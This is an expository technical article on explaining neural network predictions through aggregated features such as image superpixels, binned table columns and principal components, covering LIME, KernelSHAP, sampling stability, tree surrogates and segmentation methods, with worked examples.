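# Explaining neural network decisions through image segments, binned columns and other aggregated inputs

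## Why explain a decision in units the network does not read

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to that output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single prediction such as one patient's diagnosis, from global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Most of the methods below are local, and most of the models are neural networks, because nobody can explain a network's decision by inspecting its millions of weights.

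A trained network is a function from one list of numbers to another. ResNet-50, an image classifier used in much of this research, takes a square colour picture 224 pixels on a side. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The output is one score per class, with a thousand classes in the version trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Other networks take the columns of a table, or text cut into tokens (words and pieces of words). Pixel values, column values and tokens are the raw inputs, the units a network reads.

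### A score for every pixel

A program can compute an attribution for each of the 150,528 values, but the reader then has to make sense of 150,528 numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the explanation method LIME, that when even hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight. A heat map helps somewhat because viewers group neighbouring pixels into a head or a wheel, but they choose these groups themselves, and nobody has measured how much each group contributes.

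Pixel values are also less informative than they look, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) describes a network that learns by filling in pictures with, for instance, 75% of their patches hidden. The task is feasible because images have "heavy spatial redundancy", so a missing patch can be inferred from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses Ruderman's work on image statistics, which traced this pattern to objects. Pixel values correlate almost uniformly within an object and not at all between different objects.

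Suppose a classifier gives the class "dog" a probability of 0.9 as long as some part of the dog's head is visible, and 0.3 when all 2,000 pixels of the head are gone. Deleting any one pixel changes nothing, so each pixel gets an attribution of zero, even though removing the whole head lowers the probability by 0.6. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) makes this argument about an ideal classifier. It adds that removing one pixel of an object would not change the score whatever other pixels were present, and concludes that the object's pixels should count as one feature. The conclusion seems right, but the premise is a little too strong, because if the head's pixels are restored one at a time, the score has to rise at some point. A method that averages over every order of restoring them would give each pixel an equal share of the 0.6, which is 0.0003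 and also not much use to a reader.

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) removed square windows of pixels from photographs, filled each hole with values sampled to fit its surroundings, and recorded how the prediction changed. They expected removing a single pixel to have no effect on AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, but the effect was measurable. They found its sign (evidence for the class or against it) hard to make sense of at that scale. Windows of 10 × 10 pixels gave a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps, while very large windows gave blurred ones. The case for larger units therefore rests as much on the difficulty of interpreting a single pixel's effect as on how small that effect is. *BSED* (2023), a method for explaining object detectors, changes pixels a patch at a time because changing one pixel has so little effect. It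 then divides the patch's contribution equally among its pixels, so its pixel map actually shows the contributions of patches.

### Masks and the mapping back

Alternatively, the network can keep reading raw inputs while the explanation uses fewer, larger units, called aggregated features.

For example, a program might divide a photograph into 50 segments. A mask is a list of 50 zeros and ones, one per segment, where 1 keeps the segment's original pixels and 0 removes them. An image classifier needs all 150,528 numbers as input, so the removed pixels are filled with a replacement value, such as black, grey or the segment's mean colour (many papers call this value the baseline). The rule that turns a mask into a complete picture is called the mapping back. The network scores that picture like any other.

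In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), f is the network, z′ is the mask and hₓ maps the mask back to the network's input, so the score for a mask is f(hₓ(z′)). The subscript x shows that the mapping belongs to one photograph, whose pixels it stores. It can therefore turn a mask of fifty ones into the exact original, even though the mask holds almost no information about the photograph. The same mask would mean something else for another photograph.

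Run some hundreds of masks through the network and the result is a table with masks on one side and scores on the other. A surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear one, that reproduces this table as well as it can:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here M is the number of aggregated features, and φ₇ is the attribution of segment 7, the amount by which the surrogate's score changes when that segment is present. The regression takes the masks as input, not the image's pixels, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) makes explicit.

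Many methods aim for a particular set of coefficients, the Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features. Say a photograph has only two segments, the neck and the body of a guitar. The network scores "guitar" at 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with the neck alone, 0.3 with the body alone and 0.9 with both. The neck adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The body adds 0.2 or 0.4, which averages to 0.3. Together they make 0.8, exactly the distance between the score of the blank picture and that of the full one. In general,

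φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the network's score when the mask keeps only the features in S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the network's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes in a way that keeps or raises its contribution. The theorem assumes a given mapping from the features back to the network's input, so it doesn't help in choosing between pixels, segments or other features.

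Larger units make attributions faster to compute as well as easier to read. The Shapley sum covers every possible mask. Ten segments have 1,024 masks, while for 150,528 pixel values the number of masks has more than 45,000 digits. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) states that computing exact Shapley values is at least #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Grouping features into a hierarchy is the standard way to make the computation feasible.

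### Four kinds of unit

Segments are the natural choice for pictures. A segment, or superpixel, is a connected patch of similar pixels, such as a dog's ear, a stretch of grass or a piece of sky. The shape of the patches affects how helpful people find an explanation. Rashid and colleagues had 20 people rank four explanation maps for each of several images by how helpful they were. Maps built on regions that follow colour and outline came first in 51% of the rankings, compared with 6% for maps from the same Shapley-type calculation on rectangles. The rankings measure what people prefer, which may differ from what they understand correctly.

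The usual unit for a numerical column in a table is a bin, which is a range of values. An insurer's network may read an age of 37, while the explanation gives a weight to the bin "between 30 and 45".

Some columns belong in one group even though each is readable on its own. In data on house sales, the floor area, the number of rooms and the number of bathrooms rise and fall together, so giving each a separate attribution causes the same problem as with neighbouring pixels. Grouping the columns makes them one unit, "size", and a mask keeps or replaces all three at once.

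A principal component also combines columns, but as a weighted sum, with weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible across rows. In a tailor's table of height, arm length and leg length, the first component would be close to overall body size. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) uses both groups and components. It divides a spectrum, which consists of hundreds of readings at neighbouring energies, into chemically meaningful zones and summarises each zone by its first principal component. Because the component is a linear combination of the readings, its values can be projected back onto that stretch of the spectrum.

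The mapping back is not equally precise for all four. Once the replacement colour is fixed, a mask over segments gives exactly one picture. A bin can match many values. "Outside 30 to 45" fits both an age of 20 and an age of 80, so the method has to pick one. LIME picks at random, and Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, identified this random draw as a source of the instability that other researchers had noticed in LIME's explanations.

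### How much access a method needs

The methods described so far are model-agnostic, meaning they require only putting inputs into the network and reading its scores. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) contrasts them with model-specific methods, which need the network's internal state. Gradient methods are the main example. They measure how fast the score changes with each raw input, so they start with one number per pixel. Other model-specific methods use the activations of an internal layer. Score-CAM runs altered pictures through the network, much as LIME does, but it is model-specific because it also needs those activations.

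Danese and colleagues' own method, which is model-agnostic, shows that the units of an explanation can be much larger than a pixel. They explained a tumour classifier on pathology slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. The smallest region the method scores is a tile of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels, and explaining a slide took a median of 176 model runs. Scoring every pixel by masking one at a time would take billions of runs, which no laboratory could do, and would produce more attributions than anyone would want.

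### Interpretable representations

Researchers were fitting simple models to complicated ones before LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained networks in 1996, and Sokol and colleagues credit LIME with adding the interpretable representation to that line of work. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished x, the vector of real numbers that the model uses, from x′, a vector of zeros and ones that marks which human-readable components are present. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words and mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation gives weights to the words.

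LIME's best-known image example is a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME explained each label separately by showing the image segments that supported it. The guitar was acoustic, but the segments supporting "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

They also tested explanations on people, using a deliberately bad classifier. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call anything on snow a wolf. Its inputs were the outputs of an early Inception layer, which no person could interpret. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 subjects trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No group saw a pixel-by-pixel map, so the experiment supports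 using segments over giving no explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of unit.

In a companion piece, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) called this advantage "representation flexibility". They explained how two sentiment classifiers handled the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier reads single words, and the other, a recurrent network, reads sentence embeddings. Both explanations consist of weights on the same four words, so a reader can compare them despite the different inputs. For the recurrent network, "not" and "bad" each received a positive weight, although only the combination is positive. A linear surrogate on single words cannot express that interaction.

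Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, made a stronger claim, that the choice of units determines the question an explanation answers. With grey segments, the question is roughly "would the score for this class fall if this region were grey?" With a bin from 2 to 7, it is whether a value inside that range, rather than outside it, raises or lowers the prediction. Moving the bin's edges changes the question even though the network stays the same. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, give the example of a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. If the unit is the exact value, 0 g and 100 g both count as "absent", so the attribution compares 70 g with a mixture of much lower and somewhat higher amounts, which few people have in mind when they ask whether the sugar mattered.

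The result also depends on what replaces the hidden segments. Sokol and Flach covered all but one of the 11 segments in a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. The probability fell to 15% when they covered the segments in black, but only to 78% when they filled each one with its own mean colour.

Some questions about a decision cannot be answered in a given set of units. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone is in every segment equally, so the presence or absence of segments cannot explain the label.

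### Describing a model again, or training another one

Explaining a decision in aggregated units leaves the network's weights unchanged. One could also aggregate the data first and train a model on the result, as *Using superpixels for interpretable feature reduction in large 2D diffraction datasets* (2026) makes possible for detector images. Each superpixel is reduced to the average of its pixels, and the whole shadow of the beamstop, a part of the detector with no interesting signal, becomes a single value. A model trained on such data has superpixels as its raw inputs, so its attributions are already in readable units, and it cannot use detail within a unit that the explanation would miss. But it is a different model from one trained on the original pixels, and it may make errors on different inputs.

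Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with newsgroup posts show how different such a model can be. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a neural network, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They then deleted many words that do not generalise and trained it again on the remaining text. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on web pages about the same two subjects. The second classifier is the better one to use, but an explanation of it is a poor guide to why the first one labelled a particular post as it did.

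Some attribution methods require retraining. Shapley regression values, which Lundberg and Lee review, compare predictions with and without a feature, using a separate model for every subset of the features. With 50 features that would be about 10¹⁵ models, and Zintgraf and colleagues dismiss retraining as infeasible for deep networks on images. A retrained model can also learn to compensate for a missing column by relying on related ones, so the comparison measures how useful the column is for building a model. Masking with a replacement value instead measures how one existing network responds, but it feeds that network half-grey pictures unlike anything in its training data.

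Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a simple model on a few carefully engineered features may be the better choice if it is as accurate as the black box. That advice is useful to someone choosing a model to deploy, but it does not help a patient or an auditor who wants to know about a decision that a network has already made.

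## How a surrogate is fitted to aggregated features

Sokol and colleagues split surrogate methods such as LIME into three modules. The interpretable representation supplies the units and maps them back to raw inputs, data sampling produces altered copies for the network to score, and explanation generation fits a simple model to the scores. LIME is one set of choices, and a user could, for instance, keep its segments but replace its linear model with a decision tree. Some choices restrict others. For a table, a program can sample either the bins or the original columns, but for an image it has to sample masks, since randomly changed pixels would not make a meaningful picture.

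### From masks to coefficients

Take a photograph that a segmentation algorithm has divided into M segments. LIME draws a mask z = (z₁, …, z_M) by tossing a fair coin for each segment, so that each keeps its original pixels with probability 1/2. The mapping back then gives each pixel u in segment j the value

x_u = z_j ξ_u + (1 − z_j) ξ̄_u

where ξ_u is the pixel's original value and ξ̄_u its replacement value, by default the mean colour of the segment. By default LIME collects the network's scores y for 1,000 such pictures.

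A picture with nine tenths of its segments hidden has little to do with the original, so LIME gives it less weight in the fit. It measures closeness by the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. For a mask that keeps k segments this distance is 1 − √(k/M), and the weight is

π(z) = exp( −(1 − √(k/M))² / 2ν² )

The bandwidth ν controls how fast the weight falls as more segments are hidden, and its default is 0.25. At that value, the untouched photograph has weight 1, a copy with half its segments hidden has weight 0.50, and a copy with a tenth of its segments visible has weight about 0.02. The weight depends only on the number of hidden segments.

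The last step is a ridge regression of the scores on the masks. It chooses the coefficients φ that minimise

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) [ yᵢ − φ₀ − φ₁zᵢ₁ − … − φ_M zᵢ_M ]² + λ (φ₁² + … + φ_M²)

The sum over i measures how badly the surrogate fits the network's scores, and the term with λ penalises large coefficients. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) points out that the default λ = 1 has little effect with 1,000 samples and around 100 segments. The user usually sees the five segments with the largest positive coefficients highlighted in the photograph.

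These defaults come from the software, and the 2016 paper describes a somewhat different procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested Euclidean distance for images. They also drew the number of segments to keep at random first, so that nearly complete images were as likely as half-hidden ones. They fitted the surrogate with K-Lasso, which selects K segments using lasso regression, whose penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their weights by ordinary least squares. The LIME package's documentation lists cosine distance and ridge regression as the defaults and the lasso as one of several ways to select features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* used a third version, with Euclidean distance, a bandwidth of 1 and no penalty. Two papers that report results for "LIME" may therefore be based on different regressions.

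### What the coefficients converge to

Since the masks are random, the coefficients are too. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that they settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they derived a formula for those values. It becomes readable when the bandwidth is large, so that all masks count equally:

φ_j → 2 ( E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f] )

Here E[f] is the network's average score over all masks, and E[f | z_j = 1] is its average over the masks that keep segment j. Half of all masks keep segment j, so the formula equals the average score with the segment visible minus the average score with it hidden, where every other segment is independently kept or hidden with equal probability. The coefficient is therefore the segment's average effect in pictures with, on average, half of the other segments hidden. Removing the segment from the intact photograph may have quite a different effect.

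With many segments, a bandwidth of 0.25 has nearly the same result as a large one. If an image has 100 segments and LIME keeps each with probability one half, about 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60 segments, and the weights across that range run only from 0.34 to 0.67. A mask that keeps 90 or more segments would have a high weight, but the chance of drawing one is less than 1 in 10¹⁶, so the surrogate is hardly local. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the usual diagram of LIME, in which the samples cluster around the original input. They argue that with more than a few dozen segments, the samples form something like a hollow sphere with the original at its centre and almost nothing nearby.

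Garreau and Mardaoui checked LIME's limit on models simple enough to have a known right answer. For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, the coefficient of segment j is the sum over its pixels of weight times (ξ_u − ξ̄_u), whatever the bandwidth. This sum also connects LIME to integrated gradients. For a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise, a segment containing the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape is spread over p segments, each of those gets about 1/2^(p−1). Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with black as the replacement colour, gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

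Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as an even division of the importance among the relevant segments. The shares are equal, but with three or more segments they add up to less than the whole. A shape cut into two pieces gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If it is cut into five, it gets 5 × 1/16, or about 0.31, although it still accounts for the entire difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. All five pieces are visible together in only one of 32 pictures, so the detector rarely responds in LIME's samples. Even a few pixels of the shape count as a piece if they fall into a neighbouring segment, and the coefficient of the main segment then drops from 1 to about 1/2.

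Their theorem also gives a number of samples that is enough to bring the coefficients close to their limit with high probability. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this number grows in proportion to M⁷ e^(4/ν²). Doubling the number of segments thus multiplies it by more than 128, and at the default bandwidth the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Far fewer samples are needed in practice, and 1,000 were enough in the digit experiment. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound gives poor control when there are many segments or the bandwidth is small. Finer segmentations do need more samples, though, as the bound implies.

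### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP keeps the masks, the mapping back and the linear surrogate, and changes the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weight of a mask that keeps k of M segments as

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of different masks that keep k segments. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty mask and the full one, and KernelSHAP treats these two as constraints that the surrogate has to meet exactly: φ₀ must equal the score of the fully hidden picture, and φ₀ plus all the other coefficients must equal the score of the original. There is no ridge penalty in this regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that, fitted over all possible masks, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

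The weights in KernelSHAP and LIME favour nearly opposite masks. With 50 segments, 50 masks keep a single segment and about 126 trillion keep 25. KernelSHAP gives the 50 single-segment masks almost 13 times as much total weight as the 126 trillion. LIME's coin tosses almost never produce a single-segment mask, and if they did, the closeness weight would make it negligible. Rashid and colleagues show that, in the sampling step, the probability that LIME keeps k segments is exactly inversely proportional to the importance that the Shapley formula gives to a mask of that size.

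For a shape cut into p segments, KernelSHAP gives each segment an attribution of 1/p, because the segments are interchangeable and their attributions must add up to 1. LIME gives the same value for two segments, but for five it gives 0.06 where KernelSHAP gives 0.2. Neither value is wrong. They differ because LIME's coefficient averages over pictures with about half their segments hidden, whereas a Shapley value also gives full weight to nearly complete and nearly empty pictures.

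Nobody can run all 2⁵⁰ masks through a network, so KernelSHAP also samples them. The implementation in *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, draws masks with probabilities proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and the full mask. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms a conjecture by Covert and Lee that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many runs of the network. If the score is exactly linear in the mask, the estimate is exact once there are enough different masks to determine every coefficient.

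### An example with three segments

A network's score is seldom a linear function of the mask. Suppose a photograph has segments A, B and C, and the score is 0.9 when A and B are both visible, 0.3 when A is visible without B, and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not C is visible. If all eight masks count equally, the average score is 0.35. The average is 0.6 over the masks that leave A visible and 0.5 over those that leave B visible. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives A a coefficient of 2 × (0.6 − 0.35) = 0.5, B a coefficient of 0.3 and C a coefficient of 0. The constant φ₀ is −0.05.

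| Visible (with or without C) | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| neither | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The surrogate's predictions are all off by 0.15, so its mean squared error is 0.0225. The variance of the network's scores is 0.1075, which gives R² = 1 − 0.0225/0.1075, or about 0.79. The surrogate misses the main fact that B's effect depends on A, even though this R² would look respectable in most applications. It assigns B an effect of 0.3 regardless of A, but in the network B adds 0.6 when A is present and nothing when A is hidden. The surrogate also predicts a negative probability when both are hidden.

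KernelSHAP gives the same three attributions, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, but with φ₀ = 0.1. Its surrogate is exact for the original photograph and the fully hidden one, but is off by 0.3 when exactly one of A and B is visible. LIME's bandwidth, however, changes the attributions, because three segments are few enough for its closeness weights to matter. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the coefficients are about 0.66 for A, 0.46 for B and almost 0 for C. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the coefficients for A and B approach 0.8 and 0.6, the losses from hiding A alone or B alone in the intact photograph. These add up to 1.4, although the network's score can fall by only 0.8. A reader can't tell from the attributions alone which of these quantities they measure.

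Merging A and B into one segment gives a score of 0.9 when the merged segment is visible and 0.1 when it is not, so its coefficient is 0.8, C still gets 0, and R² is exactly 1. The fit is perfect because the interaction between A and B now takes place inside one unit, so the surrogate doesn't have to represent it. However, the explanation no longer shows that A has some effect by itself and B has none. Merging all three segments would also give a perfect fit for any network, because a line can always pass through two points. A higher R² after a change to coarser segments is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation. Merging also doesn't always improve the fit. Joining A with C leaves R² at 0.79, because A and B remain in separate units.

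Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that if a network is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested using the sampled masks to estimate how faithful the explanation is, and showing users that estimate. The LIME package returns R² along with the coefficients, but users who look only at the highlighted picture won't see it.

### Why two runs disagree

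Two runs of LIME on the same photograph draw different random masks, so they produce different coefficients. When all masks are weighted equally, the sampling error of a coefficient is roughly twice the surrogate's typical misfit divided by the square root of the number of samples. In the example above, 1,000 samples give 2 × 0.15/√1,000, or about 0.01. This error is too small to matter for segments A and B, but segment C, whose true coefficient is 0, will come out as something like +0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next.

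In a photograph with 100 segments, most segments resemble C. The network's score can change by at most 1, so few coefficients can be much larger than 0.01 unless some are negative, but the sampling error stays about the same. As expected, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* found that rankings from repeated runs on scanned documents agreed more closely with more samples, and less closely when images had more segments.

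*SLICE*, by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, shows the effect on a photograph that a network labelled "Egyptian cat". Some segments were among the five that most supported the label in one run of LIME but counted against it in another. To make explanations more stable, SLICE randomly resamples the rows of the table of masks and scores thousands of times and refits the regression each time. It drops segments whose coefficient changes sign between refits, then repeats the procedure with the rest until all signs are stable. SLICE also blurs segments instead of blacking them out, and chooses the strength of the blur for each image and network by how well a linear surrogate then fits.

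Bora and colleagues ran SLICE, LIME and BayLIME (a Bayesian variant that combines the samples with prior knowledge) 20 times on each of 100 photographs, with two networks. SLICE was clearly the most consistent in signs and rankings. The blur contributed more to this consistency than the removal of segments. SLICE was also slower, taking about 89 seconds per image on Inception v3, compared with 19 for LIME.

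SLICE also did better than LIME in a test of whether hiding the supposedly important segments lowers the score, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. The test hid segments by blurring them, as SLICE does when it fits its surrogate, while LIME had fitted its own to blacked-out segments. The blur is also so slight that SLICE's median advantage on this measure was 0.01 or less. Part of SLICE's stability comes from measuring how the score responds when a region becomes a little less sharp, which is a milder change than blacking it out.

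The strongest segments in a LIME explanation are fairly stable from run to run, and the instability is mostly among lower-ranked segments. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ten runs on each of 100 images, with the segmentation held fixed, and looked only at the ten segments with the largest average weights. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, plain LIME scored 0.889. Two variants that fill the hidden segments by inpainting, which produces more realistic pictures, were less stable, at 0.852 and 0.723. Setting the random seed makes LIME's output repeatable only by reproducing the same errors each time, which Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, call an illusion of stability.

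### Better samples

Using more samples always makes the surrogate's estimates more precise, but doubling the precision takes four times as many samples. Choosing the masks more carefully improves precision with less computation.

Rashid and colleagues noticed that LIME sometimes produces maps in which every segment has nearly the same tiny weight. This happens when the network no longer recognises anything in a half-hidden picture, so almost all 1,000 scores are close to zero and the regression has little variation to explain. Their stratified version draws a probability q between 0 and 1 for each mask and then keeps each segment with probability q, which makes all mask sizes equally likely. To correct for drawing rare sizes too often, it multiplies each mask's weight by (M + 1) C(M, k)/2^M, where M is the number of segments and k is the number kept. In tests on 150 ImageNet photographs with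 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, the scores covered a much wider range than when each segment was kept with probability 1/2, the coefficients differed more from one another, and R² was higher on average.

The correction factor makes these results harder to interpret. It gives the stratified regression the same limit as the original one, but it also removes most of the influence of the added masks. With 100 segments, it multiplies the weight of a mask that keeps 90 of them by about 10⁻¹⁵. The fit still depends on the half-hidden pictures, and there are now fewer of them, so the greater spread among the coefficients could be partly noise. However, the averaged maps of one photograph, of a hyena, highlighted the same spot with all four segmentations, which is unlikely to result from noise alone. Rashid and colleagues mention a version that gives all mask sizes equal weight, which would be close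 to the sampling that Ribeiro and colleagues originally described, but they didn't test it.

The theory is stronger for KernelSHAP. *shapr* describes paired sampling, in which, for every mask it draws, the program also scores the mask with hidden and visible segments swapped. This considerably reduces the variance of the estimates. *RelShap* (2026) describes Leverage SHAP, a method by Musco and Witter that solves the same regression but samples masks according to their leverage, a measure of how much a row of data can influence a least-squares fit. All masks of the same size have the same leverage, so the method amounts to drawing a size uniformly and then a random mask of that size. *PolySHAP* (2026) quotes a guarantee from Musco and Witter that the number of samples needed for a near-optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of coefficients. The seventh power in the LIME bound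 concerns a different kind of error, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the LIME bound is much looser than it needs to be.

Researchers also keep proposing new samplers for LIME. Bora and colleagues mention S-LIME, which uses a hypothesis test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the more recent variants and adds a method that builds the local model from pairs of adversarial examples. *ABLE* also defines stability more broadly, requiring an explanation to stay much the same when the input gets a little noise as well as when the random seed changes. None of these samplers can fix the error in the three-segment example, where the surrogate was fitted to all eight masks and was still wrong about B.

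### Surrogates that can express interactions

Adding product terms to the regression would fix this. The formula 0.1 + 0.2z_A + 0.6z_A z_B reproduces every score in the example, and its product term represents the interaction between A and B. *PolySHAP* extends KernelSHAP with such terms. However, the number of coefficients rises quickly, since each pair of segments needs its own and 50 segments form 1,225 pairs.

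The surrogate can also be a decision tree, which needs two splits for the example. If A is hidden, the score is 0.1. If A is visible, the tree checks B, and the score is 0.9 with B and 0.3 without it. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree fits such trees to LIME's masks, weighted by closeness as before, and grows them one level at a time until the error falls below a limit set by the user. Each leaf holds the probabilities of several classes, whereas LIME has to fit a separate regression for each class, and the results can be hard to reconcile.

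Real photographs also contain the opposite kind of interaction, where segments duplicate each other. In Sokol and Flach's "Eskimo dog" photograph, LIME gave the two strongest segments, which lie side by side, coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. But with all the other segments replaced by their mean colours, adding the weaker of the two to the stronger raised the probability by only 0.04, far less than its coefficient of about 0.3. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient per segment, which has to average the segment's effect over such cases.

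Sokol and Flach's main example is an image of a dog with a tennis ball, for which the network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.56% and "golden retriever" 0.42%. They first merged the computer-generated segments by hand into eight meaningful ones. LIME gave the segment with the ball an overwhelmingly positive weight, which is correct but incomplete. When that segment was hidden, the network's answer changed to "golden retriever" at 98%, and according to the surrogate tree, hiding more segments could not bring "tennis ball" back. But keeping the ball's segment visible did not guarantee "tennis ball". When two neighbouring segments were hidden instead, one of which contained part of the ball's white stripe, the network answered "golden retriever" at 91%. A user can find these results by following the tree's branches, but could not work them out from LIME's eight weights.

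An ordinary regression tree is also only approximate, because each leaf stores the average score of all the samples that end up in it. Sokol and Flach correct this after fitting the tree. For each leaf, they find the mask that hides the fewest segments while still leading to that leaf, run it through the network, and store the network's actual output in the leaf. The tree's output is then exact for those masks, provided that each mask maps back to only one picture. To be exact for every mask, a tree generally needs a separate leaf for each one. Eight segments require 256 leaves, which is feasible, but a tree that size is too large for a person to read from top to bottom and instead serves as a lookup table for a program.

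*LIMETREE* (2025), the later journal version, compares the two kinds of surrogate on several image and table datasets. The trees were more faithful than LIME at about two thirds of its complexity. The comparison favours the trees, because it measures a tree's complexity by its depth relative to the number of segments and a linear model's by its share of non-zero coefficients. With 12 segments, a tree at two thirds of full depth has 8 levels and up to 256 leaves, while the linear model has 12 coefficients. On tables, where bins do not map back to unique values, even full-depth trees were not exact. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also presents an alternative to linear surrogates, on the grounds that they miss non-linear boundaries.

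It is less clear whether people can use a tree. In a pilot study for *LIMETREE*, eight participants, six of them with a background in machine learning, had to predict how the presence of one object would affect the network's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. Yet all eight rated LIME as easy or very easy to use, and extracting an explanation from the tree by hand as difficult or very difficult. *LIMETREE* attributes this to participants misreading LIME's simpler pictures and being overconfident about them. The husky and tennis-ball examples make that plausible, but eight people are too few to establish it.

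## Dividing an image into segments and filling in the removed ones

LIME and KernelSHAP both require an image that another program has already divided into segments, and a rule for filling the segments that a mask removes. The segmentation determines how many coefficients there are and which pixels each one covers, and the fill determines which images the network scores. Users seldom think about either choice because the software supplies defaults for both.

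### Grids and clusters of similar pixels

A regular grid is the simplest division. Its only settings are the numbers of rows and columns, and it ignores what is in the picture. A 4 × 4 grid on a photograph 224 pixels wide gives 16 squares of 56 × 56 pixels. An object smaller than a square shares its coefficient with its surroundings, and a grid line that runs through an object splits the object's importance between squares. A sliding window avoids fixed grid lines. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a grey square of 29 × 29 pixels across each photograph in steps of three pixels and recorded the drop in the score at every position. This takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs of the network, and because the squares overlap, the sum of the drops has no particular meaning.

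Superpixel algorithms use the picture's colours to place the boundaries. SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and sorts the pixels into clusters with k-means. It spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. The distance D between a pixel and a centre combines both kinds of number:

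D² = d_colour² + m² (d_position / S)²

Here S is the initial spacing of the centres and m is the compactness setting. With 50 segments on a 224 × 224 picture, S is about 32 pixels, so at m = 10 a distance of 32 pixels from a centre counts as much as a colour difference of 10 units. Segments are nearly square when m is high, and become more ragged and follow edges more closely as m falls. SLIC may not produce the requested number of segments. In *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, an example from the widely used Python library scikit-image, SLIC is set to 250 segments for a small portrait and produces 196.

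LIME's default for images is quickshift, which works in the same five dimensions but has no setting for the number of segments. It estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in colour and position, then links each pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser spot. The links lead to local peaks of density, called modes, and all the pixels that lead to the same mode form a segment. The kernel size sets how wide a neighbourhood counts towards the density, so a larger kernel smooths out small peaks. A second setting, the maximum distance, cuts every link longer than a given length. Raising it restores links and merges segments, so a single run contains a series of divisions from fine to coarse. A third setting balances colour against position.

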